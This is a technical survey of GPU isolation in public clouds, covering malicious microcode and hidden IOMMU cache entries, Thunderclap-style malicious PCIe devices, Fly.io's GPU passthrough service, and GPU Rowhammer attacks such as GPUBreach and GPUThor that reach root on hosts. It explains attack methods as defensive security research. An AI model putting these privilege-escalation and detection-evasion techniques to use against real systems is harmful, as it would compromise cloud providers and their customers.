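Researchers added 4 KB of malicious code to 3 KB of existing microcode, and the total fitted within the processor's 16 KB of code memory. The added code ran in short bursts because longer ones slowed the graphics or froze the GPU. It checked five locations in GPU memory for a secret string. An ordinary GPU program activated it by filling 3 GB of GPU memory with copies of the string, which the microcode detected in all ten trials. The microcode then raised a running program's privileges by overwriting the record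 of them in main memory.

The researchers found no trace of the microcode in main memory or in the parts of the GPU's memory they examined. They carried out the full attack only with the open source Nouveau driver. With NVIDIA's own microcode, they confirmed only that they could insert simple code.

They also attacked NVIDIA's proprietary driver by changing its code while it ran in the host's kernel. The altered driver let an ordinary program map any page of main memory for the GPU. This attack did not need malicious microcode, but security software that checks the kernel's code might have detected the change.

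### Hiding an entry from the IOMMU's tables

Both attacks worked directly if the IOMMU was off or used identity mapping. If it was translating addresses, the attacker needed an entry for the target memory in the IOMMU's page tables, where security software could find it. Zhu and colleagues used the IOMMU's cache to avoid leaving an entry there. While they controlled the kernel, they added an entry, made the GPU use it so that the IOMMU cached the translation, and then erased the entry. The GPU could still access the memory through the cached translation.

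This worked only in strict mode, which people had considered the safest. In that mode, Linux discards only the cached translations for entries it removes itself, so the translation for the entry the attacker had erased stayed in the cache. In lazy mode, Linux clears the whole cache within 10 milliseconds of removing any mapping, which also deletes the attacker's translation. But an attacker who controlled the kernel could switch it to strict mode by changing one variable.

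The hidden translation lasted until other traffic pushed it out of the cache. On a nearly idle computer, it was still there after a day. With a web radio stream of about 130 kilobits per second, it lasted an hour, and the attacker could keep it for at least ten hours by using it once an hour. With a 2-megabit video stream, the attacker had to use it every minute. With a higher-quality video, the attack failed even when the attacker used the translation that often.

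A busy cloud server would usually have much more traffic than this. But servers often have several IOMMU units, and a network card is unlikely to evict the GPU's translations if the two devices use different units.

The attacker in this experiment already controlled the host's kernel and could have turned the IOMMU off, so the experiment does not show that a GPU can escape strict mode by itself. The cached translation only made the access harder to detect.

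### Could a guest load the microcode?

A guest with passthrough could have carried out part of this attack. The guest's driver normally loads the card's microcode, so an attacker with root in the guest could have loaded a malicious version onto a card like the C2075. But the guest can't write to the host's IOMMU tables. If those tables are correct, the microcode can reach only the guest's own memory, which the attacker already controls. Zhu and colleagues did not test a virtual machine.

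The microcode would be more dangerous if it kept running after the card returned to the host. Starting the normal driver should replace the microcode, but by then the host may already have given the card access to memory.

NVIDIA made this attack much harder from its Maxwell generation onwards. Those GPUs require Falcon code to be signed and prevent changes to it after it is loaded. Unsigned code can still run in a restricted mode, but Zhu and colleagues report that most Falcons on the later Pascal generation don't let unsigned code access physical memory. They did not test whether the others were exploitable. An attacker would now need a Falcon that still allows this access, a flaw in the signature check or a flaw in the signed code.

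Firmware signing does little to protect the host while the guest is running, because a passthrough guest can order transfers to any address without changing the firmware. Its main benefit is making it harder for one customer to leave behind malicious firmware that could attack the host or the next customer.

### A device that imitates a network card

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and their collaborators studied malicious devices instead. Rothwell's *Exploitation from malicious PCI Express peripherals* (2019) describes an early version of their equipment. *Thunderclap*, published the same year by Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, describes further attacks.

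They built their device from an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Earlier attack devices had mostly just tried to read and write memory, which an IOMMU can block. This one also ran QEMU's software model of an Intel network card, so the operating system loaded its usual driver for the card and began sharing memory with the device. The attacker had to connect the device through an internal slot or a Thunderbolt port, but didn't need an account on the computer. Rothwell estimated that the parts for a simpler version would cost about $150.

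According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), the team also released the design of its equipment as open source, partly to help manufacturers test their own products.

### What else is on the page

The smallest area of memory these IOMMUs can share with a device is a 4 KiB page. If a driver gives a network card a 2 KiB buffer for an incoming packet, the IOMMU has to expose the whole page, so the card can also access the other 2 KiB. On Linux, Markettos and colleagues found unrelated kernel data there, including a table of functions for rewriting network addresses. A malicious device might be able to redirect packets to another computer by changing the table.

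The problem was worse on macOS, which kept some packet data in 256-byte structures. One page holds 16 of these, so sharing one structure could expose 15 others. Each structure could also contain the address of a function that the kernel would call when it had finished with the packet. The device changed this address to make the kernel call a different function, and so opened a program with root privileges. Even an IOMMU that could share exactly 256 bytes would not have prevented this, because the packet data and the function's address were in the same structure.

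The device could also prolong its access to memory. A network card normally reports when it has finished sending a packet, and the driver then withdraws the card's access to the buffer. The malicious card never reported this, so Linux left the page accessible to it. When the kernel later reused other parts of the page, the device could read the new data, including unencrypted traffic from a virtual private network (VPN).

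On Linux, the device could bypass the IOMMU by advertising support for Address Translation Services (ATS). Linux enabled the feature, and the device could then access any memory by marking its requests as already translated.

| System | Use of the IOMMU when tested | What the device achieved | Response by early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Windows** | Most versions did not use it; Windows 10 Enterprise could protect only a small secure area | Access to all or almost all memory | Windows 10 version 1803 added protection against Thunderbolt devices, mainly on new computers |
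| **macOS** | On by default, with one set of mappings for all devices | Read VPN traffic and opened a root program | Version 10.12.4 disguised the function addresses and moved related settings out of reach |
| **FreeBSD** | Off by default; separate mappings for each device when on | Made the kernel call a chosen function | Developers did not treat malicious devices as part of their security policy |
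| **Linux** | Off by default; separate mappings for each device when on | Read private data, and reached all memory through ATS | Version 4.21, released as 5.0, turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt ports and disabled ATS |

The Windows and Linux fixes focused on external ports, so they do less for servers, where GPUs are usually in internal slots and Linux treats them as trusted. Microsoft also confirmed that unrelated data on shared pages remained a concern after its update.

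### The cost of closer protection

A driver can avoid exposing unrelated data by copying each buffer into pages that hold nothing else, but the copying takes time and the separate pages use more memory. Markettos and colleagues cite research in which immediately withdrawing access reduced throughput by as much as 80% for some fast devices.

In recordings of the memory addresses used by a network card, a storage controller and an AMD GPU, the network card often reused a small area, but the GPU accessed many small blocks spread across memory. Such scattered accesses are harder to serve from the IOMMU's cache of address translations. A cache of 64 translations covers 256 KiB with 4 KiB pages or 128 MiB with 2 MiB pages. Larger pages would make a GPU faster but could expose more unrelated data when a host driver shares a buffer.

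### Applying the results to a cloud GPU

Markettos and colleagues call the protection of virtual machines "a related but distinct problem", and Rothwell's thesis excludes hypervisors. Both consider attackers who control a device's hardware but not the computer's software, whereas a cloud tenant controls a guest's software and can affect the GPU only through its registers and the commands and firmware it accepts.

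| | Hostile guest | Compromised host driver or kernel | Hostile device |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study** | Pék and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Markettos and colleagues; Rothwell |
| **What the attacker controls** | The guest's kernel and the assigned device's driver | The host's kernel for a short time, then the GPU's microcode or driver | Every request the device sends |
| **Can the attacker change the IOMMU's tables?** | No | Yes, at first | Not directly, but the device can influence what drivers share |
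| **Most serious result** | Host crash | Hidden access to host memory | Code execution or access to all memory |
| **What a tenant with a GPU could use** | Probably the same interrupt attack, if the server lacks a fix | Malicious microcode on older cards, confined by the IOMMU | Similar methods, but only after taking control of the card's firmware or hardware |

Exposing memory to the GPU in whole pages adds little to an attack from a passthrough guest. VFIO gives the GPU access to whole pages of that guest's memory, so those pages should hold no host data. The host's normal GPU driver isn't using the card either, so the driver shares no buffers with the card.

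These weaknesses matter more when a host driver shares memory with the card, as happens with a mediated GPU, with the physical function of an SR-IOV card, and when a passthrough card returns to the host's normal driver. A guest would still need some way to influence the card's requests. If it had one, the card might read or change other kernel data on the shared pages, even with the IOMMU working correctly.

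The next customer to use a GPU could be at greater risk than the host. A passthrough GPU can normally access all of its guest's memory, so the IOMMU would not stop a card with altered firmware from reading it.

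## Fly.io and full GPU passthrough in a public cloud

Fly.io is a public cloud company that rents out small virtual machines on its own servers. It began adding GPUs in 2022 and opened them to all customers in February 2024, with prices starting at $2.50 an hour (Willison, 2024, *GPUs on Fly.io are available to everyone!*). Each GPU customer got at least one whole NVIDIA card through passthrough. Fly.io didn't know these customers, so it had to plan for some of them being hostile.

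### Separate machines, servers and assessments

Fly.io customers supply containers, each of which packages a program with the files it needs. Many services run different customers' containers on one shared Linux kernel, but Fly.io runs each container in its own virtual machine. It normally uses a small hypervisor called Firecracker. For GPUs, it used Intel's Cloud Hypervisor, which is similar but supports passthrough. Both hypervisors leave out most of the devices that QEMU imitates, so a guest has less host code to attack.

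*We Were Wrong About GPUs*, a February 2025 post on Fly.io's blog, says GPUs "terrified our security team". A GPU moves data by DMA to and from main memory, and often to other GPUs, while running whatever program the customer chooses. All of this happens outside the boundary Fly.io normally relied on.

Fly.io took two expensive precautions. First, it kept GPU customers on dedicated servers. An attacker who escaped from a GPU guest could have reached other GPU customers on the same server, but not the much larger number of customers without GPUs. However, a server with eight GPUs and enough processors for 100 ordinary machines can serve at most eight customers who each need a card, which may leave most of its processors idle. Fly.io described these servers as "drastically less utilized" than its others.

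Second, Fly.io paid two security companies, Atredis and Tetrel, for large assessments of its GPU deployment. Its security director presented the conclusions at a conference in July 2025, according to the abstract of *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025). Assessments like these can find mistakes in a provider's settings, but they reveal less about NVIDIA's hardware and encrypted firmware, which outsiders can't easily inspect.

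According to an AI-written summary of Braun's talk, Fly.io discovered NVLink cables that data-centre technicians had installed without authorization. No software setting would have prevented this, and such a cable could connect two customers' GPUs by a route that the IOMMU does not control.

### The failed attempt to share cards

NVIDIA recommended a standard Kubernetes cluster, in which GPU customers' containers would have shared one Linux kernel. It also suggested a conventional hypervisor such as VMware's. Fly.io rejected the cluster because sharing a kernel would have given up the separation between customers. Fly.io thought it could have made QEMU secure enough, but its product depended on machines that start in milliseconds.

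Fly.io then spent months trying to make NVIDIA's host drivers provide virtual GPUs to Cloud Hypervisor, but failed. At one point, its engineers edited the compiled drivers so that they would identify Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU. Multi-Instance GPU did not help either because, as far as Fly.io could tell, a partition provided an identifier for communicating with the host's driver, not a PCI device that Fly.io could assign to a guest.

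Without virtual GPUs, Fly.io couldn't sell small shares of a card. It later cut the price of NVIDIA's L40S to $1.25 an hour, according to *We're Cutting L40S Prices In Half*, but a customer who needed only a quarter of the card still had to pay for all of it. A quarter at the same rate would have cost about 31 cents an hour.

The failure also kept NVIDIA's vGPU manager off Fly.io's servers. If the attempt had succeeded, every GPU customer could have sent requests to the manager, which would have run with altered drivers on a hypervisor that NVIDIA did not support. Engineers would have had to edit the drivers again for each new version, making updates difficult.

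### Why the service ended

Fly.io attributed the weak demand mainly to commercial reasons. Most software developers wanted to send prompts to a language model run by someone else, not to manage a GPU. Customers doing serious AI work wanted large clusters of NVIDIA H100s. Some customers used the L40S regularly, but not enough to make GPUs central to the business.

Security contributed indirectly. Fly.io estimated that its precautions delayed it by a couple of months, and its insistence on fast, separate virtual machines ruled out the setups NVIDIA supported. The company still thought this was the right decision, because it had not weakened the isolation of its other products.

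In 2025 Fly.io said it would keep its existing GPU service, but it later decided to end it. In the Fly.io forum thread *GPU migration*, a customer reported receiving notice that GPUs would end on July 31, 2026. A banner on Fly.io's older post *What are these "GPUs" really?* says they would be unavailable after August 1.

### What passthrough removes and what remains

Passthrough removes NVIDIA's vGPU manager and driver from the host's attack surface, but it gives the guest's kernel direct access to a complex device that can crash the server or retain changes after the guest has gone. The table shows how far each danger has been demonstrated.

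| Danger | Who is harmed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The card's behaviour hangs the host** | Every guest on the server | Demonstrated from a guest |
| **The host can't reset the card** | The provider, and other guests if the server must restart | Demonstrated from a guest; reset faults also happen by accident |
| **A customer changes the card's settings** | The next customer | Possible with the card's normal features |
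| **A customer changes the card's firmware** | The host and later customers | Demonstrated in other settings; feared for passthrough with recent NVIDIA cards |
| **Data stays in GPU memory** | The previous customer | Demonstrated between programs; in a cloud, it depends on how the provider cleans the card |
| **A customer damages the card** | The provider | Feared |

### A silent card can hang the server

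In *GPU Security*, Marczykowski-Górecki (2024) tested passthrough on four generations of NVIDIA GPUs (Pascal, Turing, Ampere and Ada) for Golem, a network through which people rent out their computers. The attacker controlled a guest and could write to the registers that manage the card's PCI Express connection. On every GPU tested, the attacker could make the card stop responding until the whole machine was reset.

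The host was affected too. On one test machine, the host's kernel reported a soft lockup, meaning a processor had been stuck on one task for too long. The other machine froze immediately. The IOMMU could not have prevented either result, because the card stopped responding.

One likely explanation for the soft lockup is that the host was reading registers on a card that wasn't responding. Each such read times out after a set period, often up to 50 milliseconds, so a host routine that reads 1,000 registers in a row could take 50 seconds. Linux normally reports a soft lockup after about 20 seconds.

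A card can also report an "uncorrectable" error, which PCI Express can't repair by sending the data again. On Broadcom's VMware ESXi hypervisor, these errors typically send the processors a non-maskable interrupt, from which ESXi can't recover, according to Broadcom's *vSphere VMDirectPath I/O and Dynamic DirectPath I/O*. Pék and colleagues triggered the same type of interrupt with malformed messages in 2014.

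VMware therefore requires assigned devices to avoid uncorrectable errors "under normal operating conditions". That protects against badly designed cards, but a hostile guest can deliberately create abnormal conditions. Some servers can contain the damage by disconnecting the faulty card's PCI Express link. A provider should test this with a card that has stopped responding, because the two machines in Marczykowski-Górecki's tests failed in different ways.

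### Resets between customers

The provider has to reset a card before giving it to another customer. ESXi can reset a single function, either with a function-level reset or by switching it to a low-power state and back. It can also reset the whole bus or disable and re-enable the link, but these methods affect every function on the bus. ESXi allows them only if all those functions belong to the same virtual machine, because otherwise resetting one customer's device would interrupt another's.

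After Marczykowski-Górecki's attack, the unresponsive card worked again only after a reset of the whole machine. If this happened on a server with eight GPUs, each assigned to a different customer, the provider would have to either restart the server and interrupt the other seven customers or leave the card unused until they had finished.

Resets also fail without an attacker. In ESXi 8.0, a badly timed interrupt during a reset could disconnect an assigned device, according to Broadcom's *Virtual machines might not power on when configured with PCI passthrough devices*. The device could then disappear from the host's list, and the virtual machine might not start. Broadcom fixed the fault, which was not specific to GPUs, in Update 3g.

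Fly.io's pricing may have made resets more frequent. Willison noted that a GPU machine could stop when it had no work, so the customer didn't pay for idle time. If Fly.io then gave the card to another customer, the card could change hands several times a day. Even if only one reset in 10,000 failed, a provider that reset 1,000 cards five times a day would average one failure every two days.

### Settings and firmware left by the previous customer

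Some settings are meant to survive a restart. Many NVIDIA data-centre cards, for example, keep their error correction setting. A customer could turn error correction off, and the next customer might get a card that doesn't correct memory errors. The card would be working as designed, so the provider has to check such settings at every handover.

Altered firmware would be much worse. A card stores its startup firmware, called the VBIOS, in permanent memory. Marczykowski-Górecki warned that an altered VBIOS could load firmware that attacks the host or other guests by DMA. As with the microcode that Zhu and colleagues altered, the danger is greatest after the card passes to the host or the next customer and can access their memory.

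The signed firmware that NVIDIA has required since the Maxwell generation also controls access to the registers needed to change the VBIOS. Marczykowski-Górecki did not break this protection but doubted that anyone could audit it in a reasonable time, because the hardware is undocumented and the firmware is encrypted. Other researchers had already broken slightly older versions of the mechanism, and a new flaw might be in hardware that NVIDIA can't patch. These concerns are reasonable, but they do not show that a guest can change the VBIOS of a recent card.

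Firmware attacks have worked on rented servers without a hypervisor. According to a summary of Demirkapi's *Metal-as-a-Disservice* talk at the DEF CON 33 security conference, backdoors on GPU clouds survived reinstallation of the operating system. Some were in option ROMs, which are startup code stored on PCI cards. Customers of those clouds controlled the whole server, so they had more ways to change firmware than a guest with one assigned GPU has.

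An altered option ROM could still be dangerous with passthrough if a guest found a way to write one to the card. By default, ESXi does not let a virtual machine run the option ROM of an assigned card, but the server's own firmware may run it at the next restart, before the hypervisor loads. Secure Boot, if it is on, should reject code without a valid signature.

Comparing the VBIOS version with the expected one is a weak check, because altered firmware can report a false version. A stronger check is for hardware on the card to measure the firmware and sign the result, which NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing can do. NVIDIA introduced this feature widely with the H100, which was not among the four models Fly.io sold.

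### Data left in GPU memory

According to Broadcom, VMware allows passthrough only for devices whose reset leaves no readable secrets, as the PCI Express standard requires. Some cards may not meet that requirement, but a provider can test its cards by writing a known pattern to a card's memory, resetting the card and searching the memory for the pattern.

Researchers have recovered data that earlier programs left in a GPU, so leaks between customers are a realistic concern. Normal drivers often clear memory before giving it to a program, but in a passthrough cloud the next customer controls the driver and can replace it with one that reads the memory without clearing it. The provider therefore has to erase the data before handing over the GPU.

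An 80 GB A100 can write roughly 2,000 GB per second, so overwriting all of its main memory would take about 40 milliseconds. Starting a driver and checking the result would take longer. The provider also has to clear smaller memories inside the processor, which an ordinary program may not be able to overwrite completely.

Providers should clean a card before each new customer rather than after the previous one leaves, because a cleaning job scheduled for shutdown may not run if the guest crashes or the host loses power. For a similar reason, VMware recommends that manufacturers test passthrough with forced shutdowns of both the guest and the host.

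### Physical damage

Marczykowski-Górecki also considered whether a guest could damage a GPU, for example by turning off its overheating protection, but the tests did not demonstrate this. Recent NVIDIA cards restrict the relevant registers in the same way as the registers that protect the VBIOS, so an attacker would first have to defeat those restrictions.

Damaging the card is probably less attractive to an attacker than causing a crash or stealing data, but it would be harder to undo. A restart would not repair the card, and the provider might mistake the attack for an ordinary hardware failure.

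### VMware's advice and the public cloud

VMware is more cautious about passthrough than clouds that sell it to anyone with an account. Tenable's *VM* reproduces a rule from the hardening guide for vSphere 8, the product family that includes ESXi. Under the rule, administrators should give passthrough only to virtual machines that need it and compensate with security controls in the guest's operating system. The US military's rules for vSphere 8 similarly warn that passthrough gives an attacker "highly privileged access to underlying hardware and the PCI bus" and rate a violation as medium severity, according to STIG Viewer's *Virtual machines (VMs) must disable DirectPath I/O devices when not required* (2024).

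This advice works best for an organization that runs its own guests. A hospital, for example, can restrict who has root in a virtual machine that analyses scans and keep the machine's driver up to date. A public cloud normally gives root to the customer, so controls inside the guest can't protect the provider from that customer.

Marczykowski-Górecki suggested a way to keep some of those controls. The provider would run a trusted kernel and driver inside the virtual machine and confine the customer's program there without administrative privileges. The program could use the GPU but could not write directly to the registers that can make the GPU stop responding, so it would have to take over the guest's kernel before it could attack the host.

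This design would suit a container service better than one that rents out complete virtual machines, whose customers often want to choose their own kernel and driver. However, NVIDIA's driver is a large target for a hostile program. Marczykowski-Górecki concluded that neither passthrough nor containers gave a security guarantee, and recommended combining them and, where possible, limiting GPUs to trusted users.

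A cloud that can't choose its users has to rely on measures outside the guest, such as correct IOMMU settings, tested resets and dedicated servers. With these measures, there is a good case that passthrough can keep customers' data separate, but a weaker case that it can protect availability. Fly.io's dedicated servers would have kept a crash from affecting customers without GPUs, but not other GPU customers on the same server.

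### The hypervisor is still exposed

Passthrough does not protect a provider from flaws in the rest of the host. Researchers disclosed four serious ones in 2026, and an attacker needs no GPU to exploit any of them. ITScape affects only arm64 hosts and requires root in a guest with at least two virtual processors. It gives the attacker root on the host, according to VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*. Januscape affects Intel and AMD hosts that allow nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. It also requires root in the guest, and the public demonstration crashes the host, according to Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026). Zapscape has similar requirements, and its demonstrated attack runs commands as root on the host, The Hacker News (2026) reports. That demonstration ran on an emulated processor and would need changes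 to work in a real cloud, according to a comment in Red Hat's bug tracker (2026). PwnEscape is in the host's Linux networking code, not in KVM, and does not need nested virtualization, according to Yibelo's *PwnEscape*. It requires a guest connected through virtio-net, a common virtual network card. The attack leaked host memory from the cloud company Vercel's production service, but the researchers gained root on the host only in their own laboratory, according to Blanco's *PwnEscape* (2026).

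A small hypervisor does not necessarily prevent such attacks. In *Firecracker VM Escape*, Yibelo used the PwnEscape flaw to gain root on a host running Firecracker. The attack worked because Firecracker depends on the same Linux networking code as other hypervisors. Replacing QEMU reduces the number of emulated devices, but the new hypervisor still depends on the host's kernel.

Operators can block Januscape and Zapscape by turning off nested virtualization, which GPU customers rarely need. ITScape has no practical workaround, so providers that run KVM on GPU servers with arm64 processors, such as NVIDIA's GH200, need the fix.

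Passthrough makes these repairs harder to schedule, because a fixed kernel takes effect only after the host restarts, and running virtual machines usually cannot be moved to another server first. VMware's tool for such moves, vMotion, does not work with its standard form of passthrough, and KVM hosts with assigned GPUs usually have the same problem. The provider must then either interrupt customers' work, which may include a training job that has run for days, or leave the host vulnerable until that work finishes.

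## GPUBreach and the memory an IOMMU must permit

Fly.io kept NVIDIA's driver off its hosts by using passthrough. On a machine that runs the driver, the driver and the card have to share some memory, and the IOMMU has to let the card write to it. In April 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto announced GPUBreach, an attack in which an ordinary program misuses this shared memory to gain root on the machine, even with the IOMMU on.

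In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. The attacker could run programs on the GPU but had no administrative rights. The researchers did not use a virtual machine, so the implications for guests are partly inferred.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

DRAM, the usual type of computer memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and arranges the cells in rows. Accessing one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from cells in nearby rows until some of their bits change. Page tables can't prevent this effect, called Rowhammer, because the attacker never accesses the memory that changes.

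Researchers had studied Rowhammer on CPUs for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, an A6000 with GDDR6 graphics memory. The attack flipped up to eight bits across four banks (sections of a memory chip). Such flips reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

As partial protection, GDDR6 chips restore the charge in every row at least once every 32 milliseconds and give extra refreshes to the neighbours of heavily used rows. But a chip can track only a few rows, so the researchers also accessed many decoy rows to use up that capacity.

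GPUHammer corrupted other programs' data but did not let the attacker read it or take control of anything. GPUBreach uses the same kind of bit flip on a more valuable target.

### From one bit to the whole card

NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in the card's own memory. A single bit flip in the address in a page-table entry sends the attacker's program to a different page. The flip that Lin and colleagues used changed the address by 16 MB, so an entry for 1,024 MB would point to 1,040 MB instead.

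Reaching one wrong page helps the attacker little unless that page holds another of the attacker's own page tables. If it does, the attacker's program can write new entries in that table to reach any address on the card, which normally only the driver can do.

The driver's way of allocating memory made this possible. It placed the first page tables far from programs' data, but when those filled up, it allocated new ones from the same pool as the data. An unprivileged program could fill the tables, detect from small delays when the driver created a new one, and influence where the driver placed it. Keeping all page tables in a separate region would make the attack much harder.

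The researchers first had to search six banks for weak bits, which took about 21 hours and produced 34 flips, nine of them in suitable positions. A weak bit tends to flip again when an attacker repeats the same accesses, so an attacker can do this search in advance. The attack then took 17 seconds on average. Its least reliable step worked in 44% of 50 attempts, and the attacker could repeat it after a failure.

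With access to the whole card, the researchers could attack other programs that used it:

- They recovered the secret key in 44 of 1,000 runs of a program using NVIDIA's encryption library. Each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.
- They changed one instruction in a mathematics library on the GPU, which reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%.
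- They copied the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters, which took about a minute and a half per model.

### A permitted write

The attacker can also point an entry at main memory. The IOMMU still blocks access to most of it, but has to allow access to the buffers that the driver shares with the card.

Suppose the driver has given the card shared memory at device addresses 100 MB to 108 MB. If an attacker makes the GPU write to 500 MB, the IOMMU blocks the write, but it forwards a write to 101 MB. This is correct behaviour, because the card needs that memory to send messages to the driver. The IOMMU can't distinguish writes produced by the card's firmware from those produced by an attacker's program.

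Normally, only the GPU firmware and the card's memory-management hardware write to these buffers, and the driver trusted their contents. In the main example, a message from the firmware could occupy several 4 KB entries and included a count of them. The driver copied the message into a buffer with room for 16 entries but did not check that the count was at most 16. With a false count of 20, the driver would copy 80 KB into a 64 KB buffer and overwrite the data after it.

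That data included addresses the driver would later write to. Lin and colleagues used them to change the kernel's record of their program's privileges, which gave the program root. They assumed the attacker had already learned the necessary kernel addresses through a separate leak. The GPU needed a reset afterwards, but the rest of the system kept running.

### Is this a driver bug or a limit of the IOMMU?

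The missing check is a bug that NVIDIA can fix with a few lines of code. If the driver checked everything it read from the card, an attacker who controlled the card could still send false messages but could not use them to corrupt the kernel's memory.

However, the researchers found dozens of places where the driver used data from the card without checking it. In some of these, NVIDIA had written a check but included it only in debugging versions of the driver, not in the versions customers install. This suggests that the developers expected mistakes in their own code but not attacks from the card.

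The IOMMU limits the attacker to the shared buffers, but the driver still has to treat everything in them as potentially hostile. The attack surface therefore includes every message the card can send.

Markettos and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, using a specially built device that imitated a network card. GPUBreach needed no special hardware, because a program running on an ordinary GPU gained enough control to make the GPU act like a malicious device.

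The evidence for the driver fault is broader than the evidence for the bit flips. Lin and colleagues confirmed the fault in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They also tested it on an L4 server card and a laptop GPU, where they simulated the flips because they couldn't produce real ones. They demonstrated the whole attack only on the A6000.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other groups announced similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in the same month. Both attacks also start from an unprivileged program, flip bits in GDDR6 memory and take control of the GPU's page tables. GDDRHammer changes an entry in the last level of the page tables, while GeForge changes one in the directory above it. GeForge produced 1,171 flips on a consumer RTX 3060 and 202 on a second card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

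Both attacks can take over the host without a driver flaw, but only if the IOMMU is off. The attacker changes a page-table entry to point to main memory, and without the IOMMU, the GPU can reach all of it. According to the researchers' website, *GPU Memory Exploits*, GeForge lets an unprivileged user open a root shell this way.

This requirement still leaves some machines exposed, because the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, according to *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026), and a server that runs only containers can work without it. A host that assigns GPUs through VFIO normally has it on. Even with the IOMMU on, either attack would give the attacker access to the memory of other programs on the same card.

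### GPUThor and error correction

These attacks all required the card's error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that the card uses to find and repair errors in the data. The A6000 appears to store one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. If three bits flip, the card may "correct" the wrong bit and report success.

ECC had worked because bit flips were rare and almost never fell close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce far more of them. Earlier attacks had accessed the decoy rows about as often as the row causing the flips. The paper reports that the chips apply their extra refreshes only about once every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves time to access the row causing the flips much more often.

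In the same four banks of an A6000, with ECC off, the GPUHammer method produced 22 flips and GPUThor produced 57,247. The number of pairs that fall together by chance grows with the square of the number of flips. Four banks hold half a gigabyte, or about 33.6 million blocks of 16 bytes, so the expected number of pairs in the same block is roughly:

57,247² ÷ (2 × 33.6 million) ≈ 49

The researchers found 53. With 22 flips, the same formula gives less than one chance in 100,000 of even a single pair.

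They then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again. Across four banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it "corrected" wrongly without noticing. Both kinds could lead to root on the host:

- **The triple flip** did not interrupt the attacker's program, so the researchers could continue with the GPUBreach method. This worked with the IOMMU on.
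- **A double flip** makes the card stop all its programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds. The attacker could use the corrupted page table during that time. This was too short for the GPUBreach method, so the researchers gained root only with the IOMMU off.

Finding suitable bits without triggering the card's defences took about four days, and the rest of the attack took less than two minutes. The result with both protections on is important, but it depends on a single triple flip on one card. Another A6000 might have several triple flips in useful positions, or none.

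The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack reaches root with ECC on for all four cards in the study. The GPUThor paper supports this only for the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on.

The table compares the five attacks. The flip counts are for an A6000 with ECC off.

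| Attack | Flips per GB | Error correction | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPUHammer** (July 2025) | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Damaged AI models |
| **GDDRHammer** (April 2026) | 758 | Off | Off | Access to all host memory |
| **GeForge** (April 2026) | 18 | Off | Off | Root on the host |
| **GPUBreach** (April 2026) | 45 | Off | On | Root on the host |
| **GPUThor** (August 2026) | 114,488 | On | On for the triple flip; off for double flips | Root on the host |

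"Host" in this table means the machine that runs the GPU driver. In a cloud, that machine may itself be a guest.

### What a passthrough guest could do

No group has reported using these attacks to escape from a guest or to reach another guest's data. GPUBreach excludes virtual GPUs and Multi-Instance GPU from its focus. GPUThor assumes, for its attack with ECC on, that the attacker is the machine's only tenant.

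With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest, so GPUBreach would presumably let an unprivileged program there gain root in the guest. This matters to a customer who runs other people's programs in the guest, for example in containers. A hostile customer gains almost nothing new against the provider, because root in the guest already controls the GPU's page tables and transfers.

The bit flips work from inside virtual machines. The GPUThor researchers ran their cloud tests in machines they rented and controlled, and with ECC off they took over the GPU's page tables in about a minute. They did not try to attack the provider or its other customers.

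The driver's missing checks also matter if the card returns to the host's usual driver. If the customer had left altered firmware on the card, the missing checks would make false messages from that firmware more dangerous. A flipped bit alone shouldn't cause trouble by then, because the customer's program has stopped and a new driver rebuilds the page tables.

GPUThor also suggests that a customer could leave a card in worse condition. When an A6000 detects an error it can't correct, it permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. A ninth error sets a flag that makes the card eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty rules. The researchers reached that point within 18 hours. Later errors in that bank persist through resets and reboots.

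A passthrough customer could probably do the same on a similar card with ECC enabled, although nobody has reported testing this in a guest. The provider can check for this by comparing the card's number of replaced rows before and after each customer uses it.

### Cards shared between guests

A mediated GPU could be more exposed because the host has a driver that shares buffers with the card. In a successful attack, the guest might flip a bit in a GPU page table, use the corrupted table to reach memory outside its share of the card, then write false messages into the host driver's buffers. If all the guests' transfers carry the same requester ID as the host driver's, the IOMMU would permit those writes.

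Each step is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated them together. GPUBreach also relied on unified virtual memory, which moves data automatically between the card and main memory. NVIDIA disables it when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, so the published method would not work there. An attacker with root in the guest has more control over the guest's driver than an ordinary program does, and might find another way to place page tables. Lin and colleagues list the effect of Multi-Instance GPU on their attack as unknown.

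SR-IOV should make the last step harder, because the IOMMU would let a virtual function access the guest's memory but not the host driver's buffers. On a design such as Intel's, the card's additional translation table should also confine accesses through a corrupted guest page table to that guest's share of card memory. These protections would fail if the attacker could corrupt the tables that enforce them, and some of those tables may be in the memory chips under attack. These tests used NVIDIA cards, so they don't show whether Intel's or AMD's are vulnerable.

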